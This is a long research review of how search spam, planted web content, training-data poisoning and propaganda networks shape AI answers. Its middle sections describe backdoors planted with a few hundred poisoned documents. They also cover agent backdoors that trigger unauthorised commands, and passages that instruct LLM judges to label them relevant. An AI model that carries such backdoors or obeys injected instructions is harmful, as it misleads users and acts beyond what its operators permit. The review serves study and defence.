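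Most of the selected comments were already easy for readers to see. The typical selected comment had a higher score than about 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with 45% for unselected comments. It appeared 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. About 92% of selected comments replied directly to the post, compared with 53% of all comments. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but 0.5% of those selected.

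These preferences make planting harder for an honest newcomer and easier for someone who can fake votes. Liu and colleagues did not use fake votes in their experiments, but they describe artificial engagement as routine among commercial GEO providers. In Goyal and colleagues' data, an author's reputation was not significantly associated with selection, so an old account may matter less than early votes on the comment. The system also favoured formal writing and comments with links, and disfavoured descriptions of personal experience, preferences that marketing copy can easily meet.

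The audit only observed what the system selected, so it can't establish that votes caused the selection. Useful comments may both attract votes and suit an AI answer. Goyal and colleagues checked whether an unmeasured difference in relevance could explain their main results, and the association with visibility remained.

When the system retrieved the same posts in two runs of a question from one of the larger communities, its answers were nearly identical about 90% of the time. The system also removed most signs that a claim came from one person. Words such as "I" and "my" fell from 3.3% of the text in the quoted comments to 0.06% in the answers. Someone who reads that a product works well may not realise that the claim comes from a single user's comment.

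A successful Reddit comment won't reach every AI system. When Goyal and colleagues put 1,000 of their questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 with web search available, only 18 of the 4,932 citations were to Reddit. This agrees with the result for OpenAI's deep-research agent. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' survey found that Reddit was the most-cited domain for Google's AI search and Grok.

### Why did the hot-dog article work?

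In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain changed AI answers with one article on his own website, after hearing from a search specialist that companies were doing this. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recalls ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and putting himself first, based on a South Dakota contest that never happened. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the article took 20 minutes to write and that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim.

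Germain's article worked in a day, even though he says his site doesn't get much traffic. Liu and colleagues put 40 articles on a WordPress site and waited a week, but theirs failed. Neither the waiting time nor the choice of AI services explains the difference, because Liu and colleagues waited longer and also tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search.

Competition is the most likely explanation. The WordPress articles were about real places, and a rival article on a favoured platform addressed the same questions. Germain had no competitors on his subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data on searches for the topic showed a flat line, which made it easy to dominate. Perplexity also used Luo and colleagues' unoptimised websites about an invented subject, which supports this explanation.

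The site itself may also have helped. An established journalist's website is likely to have links from other sites and regular visits from search crawlers, even if few people read it. Germain published a second article on the same site, about invented traffic officers who were good at hula-hooping, and Google's AI Overview presented them as real when his interviewer looked them up. But this subject also lacked competing content, so the result doesn't show how much the site contributed. Separating the two effects would require publishing the same article on a brand-new site.

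Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published an article claiming she had won a more recent hot-dog contest in Paris, but the AI system she tried to influence still named Germain as the champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because the BBC and several blogs had mentioned his claim by then. The BBC article said the claim was false, so if Germain is right, a correction may have helped keep it in the AI system's answer. The coverage can't explain his original success, which came before it.

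Germain sees the same method used in more serious areas. He says he found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a company's fake study. He also mentions an unnamed study in which ChatGPT answered about 44% of "best product" questions by citing a company blog post that ranked the company's own product first. Those products may still be good. But if the figure is roughly right, self-hosted pages often reach AI answers to commercial questions, and Liu and colleagues' WordPress result is not typical.

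### Conditions that make an answer easy to change

The best-supported explanation for why so little content can change an answer is a lack of other pages on the subject. The Cactus Gravity Protocol appeared in far more answers than the debate about programmers did, and Germain's article succeeded, whereas Notopoulos's had to compete with an existing claim. Competing pages don't always prevent manipulation, though. Marketplace mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones.

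Publishing on a site that the AI system already cites also helps, especially when other content competes on the same subject. In Liu and colleagues' travel experiment, the article on the favoured platform won all five times. Germain's success suggests that such a platform is unnecessary when nothing else has been published on the subject. The right platform depends on which AI system is the target, because an article on Baidu's publishing platform may reach Wenxin but not ChatGPT.

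A question without a settled answer seems easier to manipulate mainly when the answer is a list or when few people have written about it. An agent asked for good Mexican restaurants near Austin can add one more name without contradicting any of its sources. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, Co-STORM recommended an invented restaurant alongside real ones. Whether AI will replace junior programmers is also unsettled, but planted articles had almost no effect on those answers. A false answer to a factual question would have to displace the correct one, but none of these experiments tried this with a well-documented question, so they don't directly measure how much harder it would be.

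The evidence that recency helps is weaker. AI systems can pick up new pages quickly, as Doubao did an hour after the $14 purchase, and the University of Toronto's comparison found that AI search cited newer pages about electronics than Google did. But no experiment here published the same claim on pages of different ages. In two cases the older text did better: Reddit Answers favoured early comments, and Germain's claim beat a more recent rival. Being early may matter more than being new, though a planted page can be both if its subject has just emerged.

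## How does search spam get into a model's training, and what keeps it out?

Search spam gets into training data. The clearest evidence is a set of Chinese gambling and pornography phrases in the vocabulary of OpenAI's models. Filters remove most low-quality pages, but they measure how a page is written rather than whether it is true, so a fluent false review can pass. In experiments, a few hundred planted documents were enough to train a model to produce an odd automatic response. Changing its output about a well-known subject seems to be harder, and nobody appears to have traced a search manipulation campaign into the weights of a deployed model.

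### Which pages does a crawler copy?

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that publishes a new copy of part of the web every month. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, cites a Mozilla Foundation report that found 64% of 47 language models used a filtered version of the archive. More than 80% of GPT-3's training tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes) came from Common Crawl.

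No crawler can copy everything, so Common Crawl visits some sites more often than others. It prioritizes sites by harmonic centrality, which measures how close a site is to the rest of the web. Every other domain adds 1 to a site's score if it is one link away, 1/2 if it is two links away, 1/3 if it is three, and so on.

A link farm can raise this score only slightly. As a rough example, suppose a site is four links away from each of 100 million domains, which gives it a score of 25 million. A farm of 10,000 domains that link straight to the site adds at most 10,000. One link from a major hub that shortens every path from four steps to three adds more than 8 million. Burns, who works for Common Crawl, also advises that one link from a site at the core of the web could do more than dozens from isolated sites. A spammer who can buy or plant such a link therefore gains more from it than from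 building a farm.

Common Crawl's crawler also uses PageRank, the older measure that link farms were designed to exploit. *Unsupervised Domain Ranking in Large-Scale Web Crawls* compared ways of setting crawl priority to avoid spam, using two academic crawls of 6.3 billion and 1 billion pages. PageRank-style methods did clearly worse than methods that trace incoming links back step by step.

SEO consultants already track these scores, and one consultant has built a free tool that covers about 18 million domains. Burns argues that crawling a domain more often makes it appear more in training data, but he doesn't measure this. Extra copies of the same page add nothing if the developer removes duplicates across crawls.

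### What do the filters remove?

Developers run the raw archive through several filters before training. The order and details vary, but each filter is good at removing a certain kind of spam.

| Step | What it removes | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| URL blocklist | Sites already known for pornography, malware or spam | New sites, and spam on reputable sites |
| Text extraction | Menus and most advertisements | Articles and readers' comments |
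| Rules on length, symbols and repetition | Keyword stuffing and near-empty pages | Anything in normal paragraphs |
| Language filter | Pages in other languages, strings of random characters | Nonsense made of real words |
| Deduplication | Copies and near-copies | The same claim in new words |
| Quality classifier | Pages unlike the encyclopedic or educational text it learned to prefer | Polished marketing and machine-written articles |

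Some of the rules are very simple. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-written text, lists several from Dolma, an open training dataset. One discards pages with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words. Another deletes every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark, and discards the page if this removes more than half of its lines. The researchers dropped the half-of-lines condition because it also rejected many valid pages with long footers and other standard text. Stricter rules would catch more spam, but they would also remove good text.

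The false review of the Halden 3 would probably pass all of these steps, because it is original text in normal English on a site that no blocklist includes. If the manufacturer had a language model write a hundred reviews in different words, deduplication would not stop those either.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment planted on someone else's page would reach a training set. The researchers took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced the existing comments with planted ones in their own copies, without posting anything on live sites, and ran the altered pages through the open pipeline behind a newer version of Dolma.

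Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the remaining pages, 28.8% passed the blocklists and the rules on form, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier. Deduplication made no difference. Overall, about 4% of the planted comments got through. The paper's headline figure is 0.13% because it is calculated over all pages in the sample, including the large majority that had no comments.

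Most of the 96% loss was unrelated to the planted text. The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of the altered pages, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. A manipulator can make up for such losses by posting on enough pages. But the estimate covers only one pipeline, and commercial developers may filter more strictly.

The same paper reports two cases where filtering works better. Text in automated advertisements never reached the training set, because Common Crawl saves each page before its scripts run and load the ads. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived, because a good rewrite preserves clear statements, including false ones.

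Even nonsense occasionally gets through the filters. Some website owners use a tool called Nepenthes, which traps AI crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found one of these pages in FineWeb, a widely used dataset made from Common Crawl. The page contained phrases such as "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. When the researchers reproduced FineWeb's pipeline, it kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages and removed the rest. A coherent false article has few of the defects that got those pages removed.

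The researchers recommend that developers check either the accuracy of content or its source. Checking the source is easier. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European language model whose developers applied extra filters to Russian-language pages, partly because of the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian sites. They also filtered by topic, since Russian law suppresses some opinions and leaves the state's view overrepresented. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, handling comments separately from articles, and comparing copies of a page saved at different times to find added text. They did not test how well these measures work.

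### Gambling phrases in OpenAI's vocabulary

Developers build a model's list of tokens before they train it, and the list preserves traces of the text they used to build it. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, until the list reaches the desired size. A long phrase becomes a single token only if it is very common in the text.

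Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, examined the vocabulary that GPT-4o shares with several later OpenAI models, including GPT-5. That vocabulary has more than 1,600 Chinese tokens of at least three characters, and a panel of six experts classed 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted. Gambling accounted for 27.7% of all the long tokens and pornography for 13.2%. The other polluted tokens were related to video streaming or unofficial game servers, or were simply odd. Some of these, such as "watch online", are not necessarily spam.

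For other companies' models, the researchers trained a detector that also used the top ten Google results for each phrase. It classed 1.7% of the long Chinese tokens as polluted in BLOOM, 1.0% in Alibaba's Qwen and 0.2% in DeepSeek. It found none in OpenAI's older GPT-4 vocabulary, but that vocabulary may contain few long Chinese tokens, and the paper doesn't report the number.

Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua then used the vocabularies to estimate how much spam was in the training data. Byte-pair encoding generally adds common tokens first, so a token's position in the vocabulary roughly indicates how frequent it was. On mC4, an open dataset, this method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, while a direct check found 2.14%. For GPT-4o, the researchers estimated that pages related to one pornographic actress made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training text, and that her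 name appeared about 2.6 times as often as a common polite greeting. OpenAI hasn't published its training data, so nobody outside the company can check the GPT-4o estimates.

OpenAI could have chosen the tokens from a rough sample and cleaned the data before training, so spam in the vocabulary doesn't prove that the models were trained on spam. GPT-4o correctly explained 43.7% of the polluted tokens, compared with 88.0% of normal ones, and often couldn't repeat the polluted ones, as you'd expect from a model that had rarely seen them. But the models also tended to answer one polluted phrase with another, which suggests that they had seen such phrases together. The researchers think the phrases were present in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and absent from the later stages.

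The same paper shows how this kind of spam can survive filtering. A Chinese news page in mC4 was mostly normal text, but one gambling phrase appeared 67 times at the top and bottom. A filter that keeps or discards whole pages can't remove the spam without also removing the article. The spammers probably wanted to rank in search engines and weren't thinking about AI, but OpenAI's models still inherited the phrases.

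### How many planted documents are enough?

Early research on deliberate data poisoning looked for weak points in particular datasets. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. The first is that some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the content later, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what the developer receives. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image dataset, this way at about $60. The second is the timing of snapshots. Someone who knows when a dataset will copy Wikipedia can edit an article just beforehand, and the copy keeps the edit even if volunteers undo it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

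Both problems can be addressed with little effort. The publisher of a dataset can include a digital fingerprint of each file, so that developers can discard any file that has changed since. The people who make the snapshots can vary the timing or wait until volunteers have reviewed recent edits. But developers who check fingerprints will also discard pages that changed for harmless reasons. Neither measure catches false text that was already on the page when the first crawler arrived, so the Halden review would pass both.

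Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage, which made large models look safe because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. The poisoning failed with 100 documents but worked on every size of model with 250, although those made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

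Each planted document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The trained models wrote gibberish after the trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. Security researchers call this kind of hidden reaction a backdoor.

Teaching a model to react to a trigger differs from changing a belief because only the planted documents taught the model how to react, so nothing else in the data contradicted them. A false claim about a famous phone would have to compete with thousands of accurate pages. A manipulator also wants the claim to appear when people ask ordinary questions, without a secret phrase. As with search results, obscure products such as the Halden 3 are probably easier targets, but these experiments did not test any.

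The number 250 isn't fixed either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) planted similar behaviours and found that a model's sensitivity depended on its size and how far along it was in training. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

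### Do planted opinions survive further training?

In practical terms, *Layer of Truth* (2025) defines a model's belief as whichever of two endings to a statement, one true and one false, the model gives the higher probability. Its experiments test how beliefs change by training a model further on text about selected facts, in which 10% to 100% of the statements are false. A manipulator could hardly reach even 10% for a fact that thousands of pages report correctly, but for a product with five reviews, a single false one makes up 20%.

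Graf and colleagues tested something closer to advertising by planting short comments in the training data that favoured one real brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then had the models complete new comparisons. Without planted comments, completions from their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the promoted brand 52.5% of the time. The figure rose to 63.7% when planted comments made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and to 71.5% at 0.1%. The smaller share is roughly 520,000 tokens, not much more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

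Training the model on clean examples of helpful conversations removed most of the effect. The smaller dose then raised the preference by only 2.3 percentage points and the larger one by 2.6. With 20 test comparisons for each pair of rivals, differences of that size could be chance. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect at the larger dose, while the two largest kept less than 15%. If this trend continues, ordinary assistant training protects large models quite well against planted opinions.

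In an October 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for a backdoor. They planted a rule that made an AI agent run an unauthorised command when certain trigger text appeared, then put the models through a full course of further training on clean data. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests.

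That result required 0.1% of the data, which by the paper's ratios is about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a less effective type of trigger, the rate was 1.4%. That trigger reached only 10.5% even at the full 0.1%.

The two trends may be compatible. Clean training includes many examples of answering questions fairly, which may weaken a preference for Citroën, but none that contain the secret trigger, so nothing in it trains the model to stop responding to the trigger. The studies also measured success differently. One counted a single command in 32 attempts as a success, while the other required the preference to show up on average. Neither study establishes whether today's much larger models would keep a planted opinion.

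The poison behind such a backdoor would be difficult to filter out. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary prose worked better than poison written as sample conversations, which is easier to detect. They consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. False product claims have no equivalent check, because a program can recognise a forbidden command far more easily than a false sentence.

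### Clicks and machine-written labels

Spam can also distort the data that rankers learn from, including clicks. If someone pays for thousands of fake clicks on a page, users will appear to prefer it in the ranker's training data. The page then moves up, more real people see it, and their clicks can keep it there after the fake ones stop.

Google's correction for position should weaken the last part of this cycle, but that correction alone can't separate fake clicks from real ones. No public experiment seems to have measured how much click fraud affects AI answers.

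More is known about relevance labels, which record whether a page fits a query and are used to train rankers. People used to write all of them, but language models now write some because they are cheaper. *Judging the Judges* (2025) documents a challenge that University College London, several other universities and Microsoft organised to collect labels written by language models.

Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, compared labels from several models with those of human judges. Some models agreed with people about as often as people agree with each other. However, the models were more likely to label a passage as relevant, especially if it contained the words of the query. The researchers then inserted query words into random and irrelevant passages, and many models fell for it. They also tested passages that simply instructed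 the model to label them as relevant. (The paper's subtitle, "best café near me; this paper is perfectly relevant", demonstrates both tricks.)

Keyword stuffing is one of the oldest forms of search spam, and search companies have spent decades learning to discount it. A ranker trained on such labels could learn to reward it again. The experiment didn't train a ranker, so it doesn't show how much worse one would become, and newer models may be less susceptible to keyword stuffing. Since the models were more reliable when they rejected a passage, a developer could accept the negative labels and have people check a sample of the positive ones.

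### Agents that learn by searching

An agent trained to search using rewards has some protection against planted pages, because a wrong answer earns no reward. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method that rewards an answer only if it exactly matches a known one.

This protection has gaps. A spam site can copy correct facts, and an agent that finds right answers there may learn to rely on such sites. The answer key can also be wrong. If a developer generates questions and answers from web pages and one of those pages contains a planted claim, training rewards the agent for repeating it.

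Some researchers do train on the real web. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *WebSeer*, trained an agent this way that answered 90.0% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Others avoid live search because it is expensive, unreliable and hard to reproduce, and they have found several substitutes:

- *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) uses a fixed copy of the web for training and switches to live search only afterwards.
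- *REDSearcher* (2026) uses a copy of Wikipedia along with stored search results.
- *SearchGym* (2026) uses an artificial set of documents built from verified facts. Its agent did 10.6% better on average over nine benchmarks than a comparable agent with web access.
- ZeroSearch, one of the systems in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), has a language model play the role of the search engine. It gradually lowers the quality of the documents so that the agent gets practice with bad sources.

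These methods keep out new spam, although their developers chose them for other reasons. Stored results can still contain spam that was present when they were collected. *REDSearcher* stores the pages its developers collected while generating the training questions, so a planted page that corrupted an answer could remain available in every later training run. How often this happens is unknown, as is how much commercial developers train on live search.

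### Model collapse and older human text

Machine-written spam could contribute to model collapse even if every sentence in it were true. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites Shumailov and colleagues' 2024 paper among those that warned of such collapse. Small errors accumulate as each model trains on the output of earlier ones. Rare facts and unusual phrasing are likely to disappear early, because a limited sample may leave them out of the next model's training data.

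Suppose a researcher estimates the average height of a population from 1,000 people. She then generates 1,000 artificial heights around that estimate, estimates the average again from those alone, and repeats the process. Each round adds a new random error of about the same size, so after ten rounds the variance of her estimate is ten times what it was with real data.

Now suppose she keeps all the earlier heights and adds the new ones. In round ten, the new batch is a tenth of the data, so its error moves the average only a tenth as much. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is about 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from this limit.

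Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) challenged the more alarming predictions about model collapse in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They found that collapse no longer occurred when generated data accumulated alongside real data instead of replacing it. This is arguably closer to what happens on the web, since old pages remain in archives when new ones appear.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that mixing in real data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that collapse can be worse in larger models. Despite the apparent conflict, this result and that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues can both be right, because they rest on different comparisons. *Strong Model Collapse* keeps the total amount of data fixed and tests whether a mixture does worse than real data alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested whether errors keep growing from one generation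 to the next. A mixture can do worse than pure human text without its errors growing indefinitely. *Position* (2025) traces much of the dispute to such differences in what researchers mean by collapse.

By 2026, researchers broadly agreed that models collapse when each generation trains only on the previous one's output. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that this collapse is unavoidable under its assumptions, but also reports that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* (2026) concludes that carefully accumulating data can avoid catastrophe, although synthetic data still causes problems. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulation prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero, but constructs artificial cases where models still collapse quickly.

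It is uncertain how much text humans will write for the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) cites two reports by the marketing firm Graphite. AI creates more articles than humans do, according to the headline of the October 2025 report, but an equal number according to the headline of the May 2026 report.

Keeping older human text is a good defence against a general loss of quality, but it does little against manipulation. An archive from 2020 can preserve the variety of human writing, but it contains nothing that would help correct a false claim about an air purifier released in 2026.

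### Has a campaign reached a deployed model's weights?

The best evidence that organised publishing can change a commercial model through its training data concerns state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined six studies. In two of them, commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. In another, models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The researchers describe this last comparison as correlational, so other differences between the countries could explain part of it.

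Unlike most spammers, state media can supply a large share of the text written in a language, and they don't need to manipulate search rankings to do it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media accounted for up to 17.8% of web data in some smaller languages, with the highest share in Uyghur. The gambling phrases in OpenAI's vocabulary are a closer example of search manipulation, but they show only that spam was in the data, not that anyone changed a model's answers to factual questions.

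To trace a spam campaign into a model's training, researchers would need a claim that appears nowhere else and a model that repeats it with web search turned off. The experiments on AI search have already produced suitable claims, such as the figures Liu and colleagues made up about the Cactus Gravity Protocol. If a future model can repeat those figures without searching, it will have been trained on their articles or copies of them.

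## Do propaganda networks shape AI answers, or do they fill gaps in the web?

Propaganda networks do both. Pro-Russian propaganda reaches AI answers mostly when a question concerns something that few other sites have covered, and a network that republishes millions of articles will fill many such gaps whether or not it aims to. Audits have found that anywhere from 5% to 71% of answers repeat Russian claims, a range that is wide largely because the audits used different questions and counted different things. Most of the evidence concerns pages that AI systems found by searching. Nobody seems to have shown that a model learned a false claim in training from Pravda, the best-known network.

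### The Pravda network

Pravda (Russian for "truth") is a network of automated websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. It has no connection to the Russian newspapers of the same name. The sites carry no original articles, according to *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), a report by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. They repost videos and translate other outlets' texts, partly to get around sanctions. The broadcaster NDR found that the German-language site published more than 800,000 articles in three years and that 80% of its sources were Telegram channels, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

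The network is large but has few readers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* counts 182 domains and subdomains targeting at least 74 countries and regions, and estimates that they publish at least 3.6 million articles a year. Yet one of the network's main English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month, and its Telegram channels averaged 43 followers.

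Because of this mismatch, some researchers suspected that the intended readers were machines. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) argued that the network appears to be set up to flood language models with pro-Kremlin content. The group called this LLM grooming, meaning publishing in bulk to make language models absorb or repeat a narrative. Eight days later, NewsGuard said in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that it had confirmed the network was doing this deliberately.

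The evidence that the Pravda network set out to influence AI is weaker. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But Dougan has his own fake local news sites, and NewsGuard doesn't say that he runs Pravda. The French agency Viginum found that the network uses search engine optimisation, but sites also use this to attract human readers. Its tiny readership could just mean that a cheap operation failed to find an audience.

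Leaked documents from another Russian operator, the Social Design Agency, are more explicit. They include a plan to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms through about 200,000 German web pages and at least 100 edits a month, according to Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. So at least one operator wanted to groom AI systems, but this doesn't show that it succeeded. Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

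### Five audits

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Six weeks after it published the results, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 yes-or-no questions to four chatbots, running the tests from Manchester and Bern. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, they concluded that data voids, or gaps in what the web covers, explained the results better than grooming did. For *Talking points*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) audit, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked chatbots about five broad topics related to the war in Ukraine.

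Two 2026 audits examined other sources of Russian propaganda. The British think tank Demos used claims from the EU-sanctioned Foundation to Battle Injustice, and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports the results. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) took its questions from topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover.

| Audit | Systems | Questions | Answers | Main result | Answers linking to Pravda |
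|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Copilot and Gemini | 15 false claims, each in a neutral, a leading and a malicious version | 450 | 34% repeated the claim | 12% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 | 13 yes-or-no questions, some broad and some narrow | 416 | 5% supported the claim | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek | 15 questions on broad topics, in five languages | 300 | 18% cited a Russian state-attributed source | Under 1% |
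| Demos, July 2026 | Five models | Claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice | 3,000 | About 17% supported or amplified the claim | Not reported |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 128 per model | 70% and 71% repeated the claim | Not reported |

### Why the rates differ so much

NewsGuard's audit and the one by Alyukov and colleagues found links to the Pravda network about equally often, in 12% and 8% of answers. They differed more in how often chatbots repeated the network's claims, at 34% in NewsGuard's audit and 5% in the other.

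Part of this comes from how the answers were scored. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim, even with a caveat. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Of the 34 answers in their study that linked to Pravda, only four used the link to support a false claim. In the other 30, the chatbot rejected the claim, but only one of those answers identified the site as a source of disinformation. Ten presented Pravda's story as one of the "conflicting reports", which hardly counts as a refutation.

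Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of failing to distinguish claims that a chatbot repeated from claims that it flagged as disinformation. But under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that called the claim misinformation counted as a debunk, so the criticism applies mainly to answers with vaguer warnings. Their complaint that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts is stronger.

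Results also depend on how a question is phrased. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a user who wanted the chatbot to produce misinformation, and another third assumed that the claim was true. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots explained a ban that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked *whether* he had banned it, and no chatbot linked to Pravda. ISD's audit measured the effect of phrasing more directly. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions, and 24% of answers to malicious requests for supporting evidence. The neutral figure is probably closest to what most people would see, but someone who has already seen a rumour on social media may well ask a leading question about it.

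The choice of chatbot matters at least as much. In April 2025, Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda, Grok gave the other six, and ChatGPT and Gemini gave none. ISD did not test Copilot, which may be one reason Maristany de las Casas found only two links to the network in 300 answers.

Chatbots' answers also change as fact-checkers debunk false stories. NewsGuard reported that four of ten chatbots repeated a story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump. A November 2025 article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot called this story and the one about Truth Social false and linked to fact-checkers. By then, publicity around NewsGuard's audit may have helped fill the gap.

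NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found in May 2025 that chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time. This figure includes answers that neither repeated nor refuted a claim, so the comparable figure for March is 52%, not 34%. The chatbots may have improved, or the later claims may have been easier to counter.

Some other widely quoted figures don't measure how often chatbots repeat falsehoods. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that "state-aligned propaganda" appeared in 57% of answers about global conflicts in a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. That study measured how often AI platforms cite state-aligned media, which can be accurate on a given point.

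In a January 2026 audit, Policy Genome, a Ukrainian initiative, asked six models about seven Russian narratives in three languages. According to Channel 24's *Заставляют врать о войне*, the Western models were mostly accurate. DeepSeek supported Russian propaganda in two of its seven Russian-language answers (29%) but in none of its English or Ukrainian ones. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, did so in six of its seven Russian answers (86%). These samples are small, and Alice's behaviour can be explained without a propaganda network. It once wrote an accurate answer about the massacre in Bucha and then replaced it with a refusal, which looks more like censorship by the operator.

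The newest test of general performance found fewer problems. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions, developed with NewsGuard, about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. According to NPR's headline, the chatbots "did surprisingly well".

### Low averages and empty topics

A chatbot that rarely cites propaganda on average can still cite it every time on certain questions. Alyukov and colleagues asked each chatbot each question eight times. None of the 96 answers to their three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, linked to Pravda. But Copilot linked to it in all eight of its answers to each of three narrower questions, which were about American biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, NATO facilities in Odesa, and an official who had supposedly stolen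 $46 million. Narrow questions did not always produce links, and one about a story of NATO generals killed in Sumy produced none.

The results were much worse when GDI drew every question from a data void. Claude and Mistral each repeated about 70% of the claims, although "repeated" again includes answers with a warning. Mistral stated the claim as fact in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%. That works out to roughly 34% and 20% of all answers about such claims, still several times the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found with a mixed set of questions.

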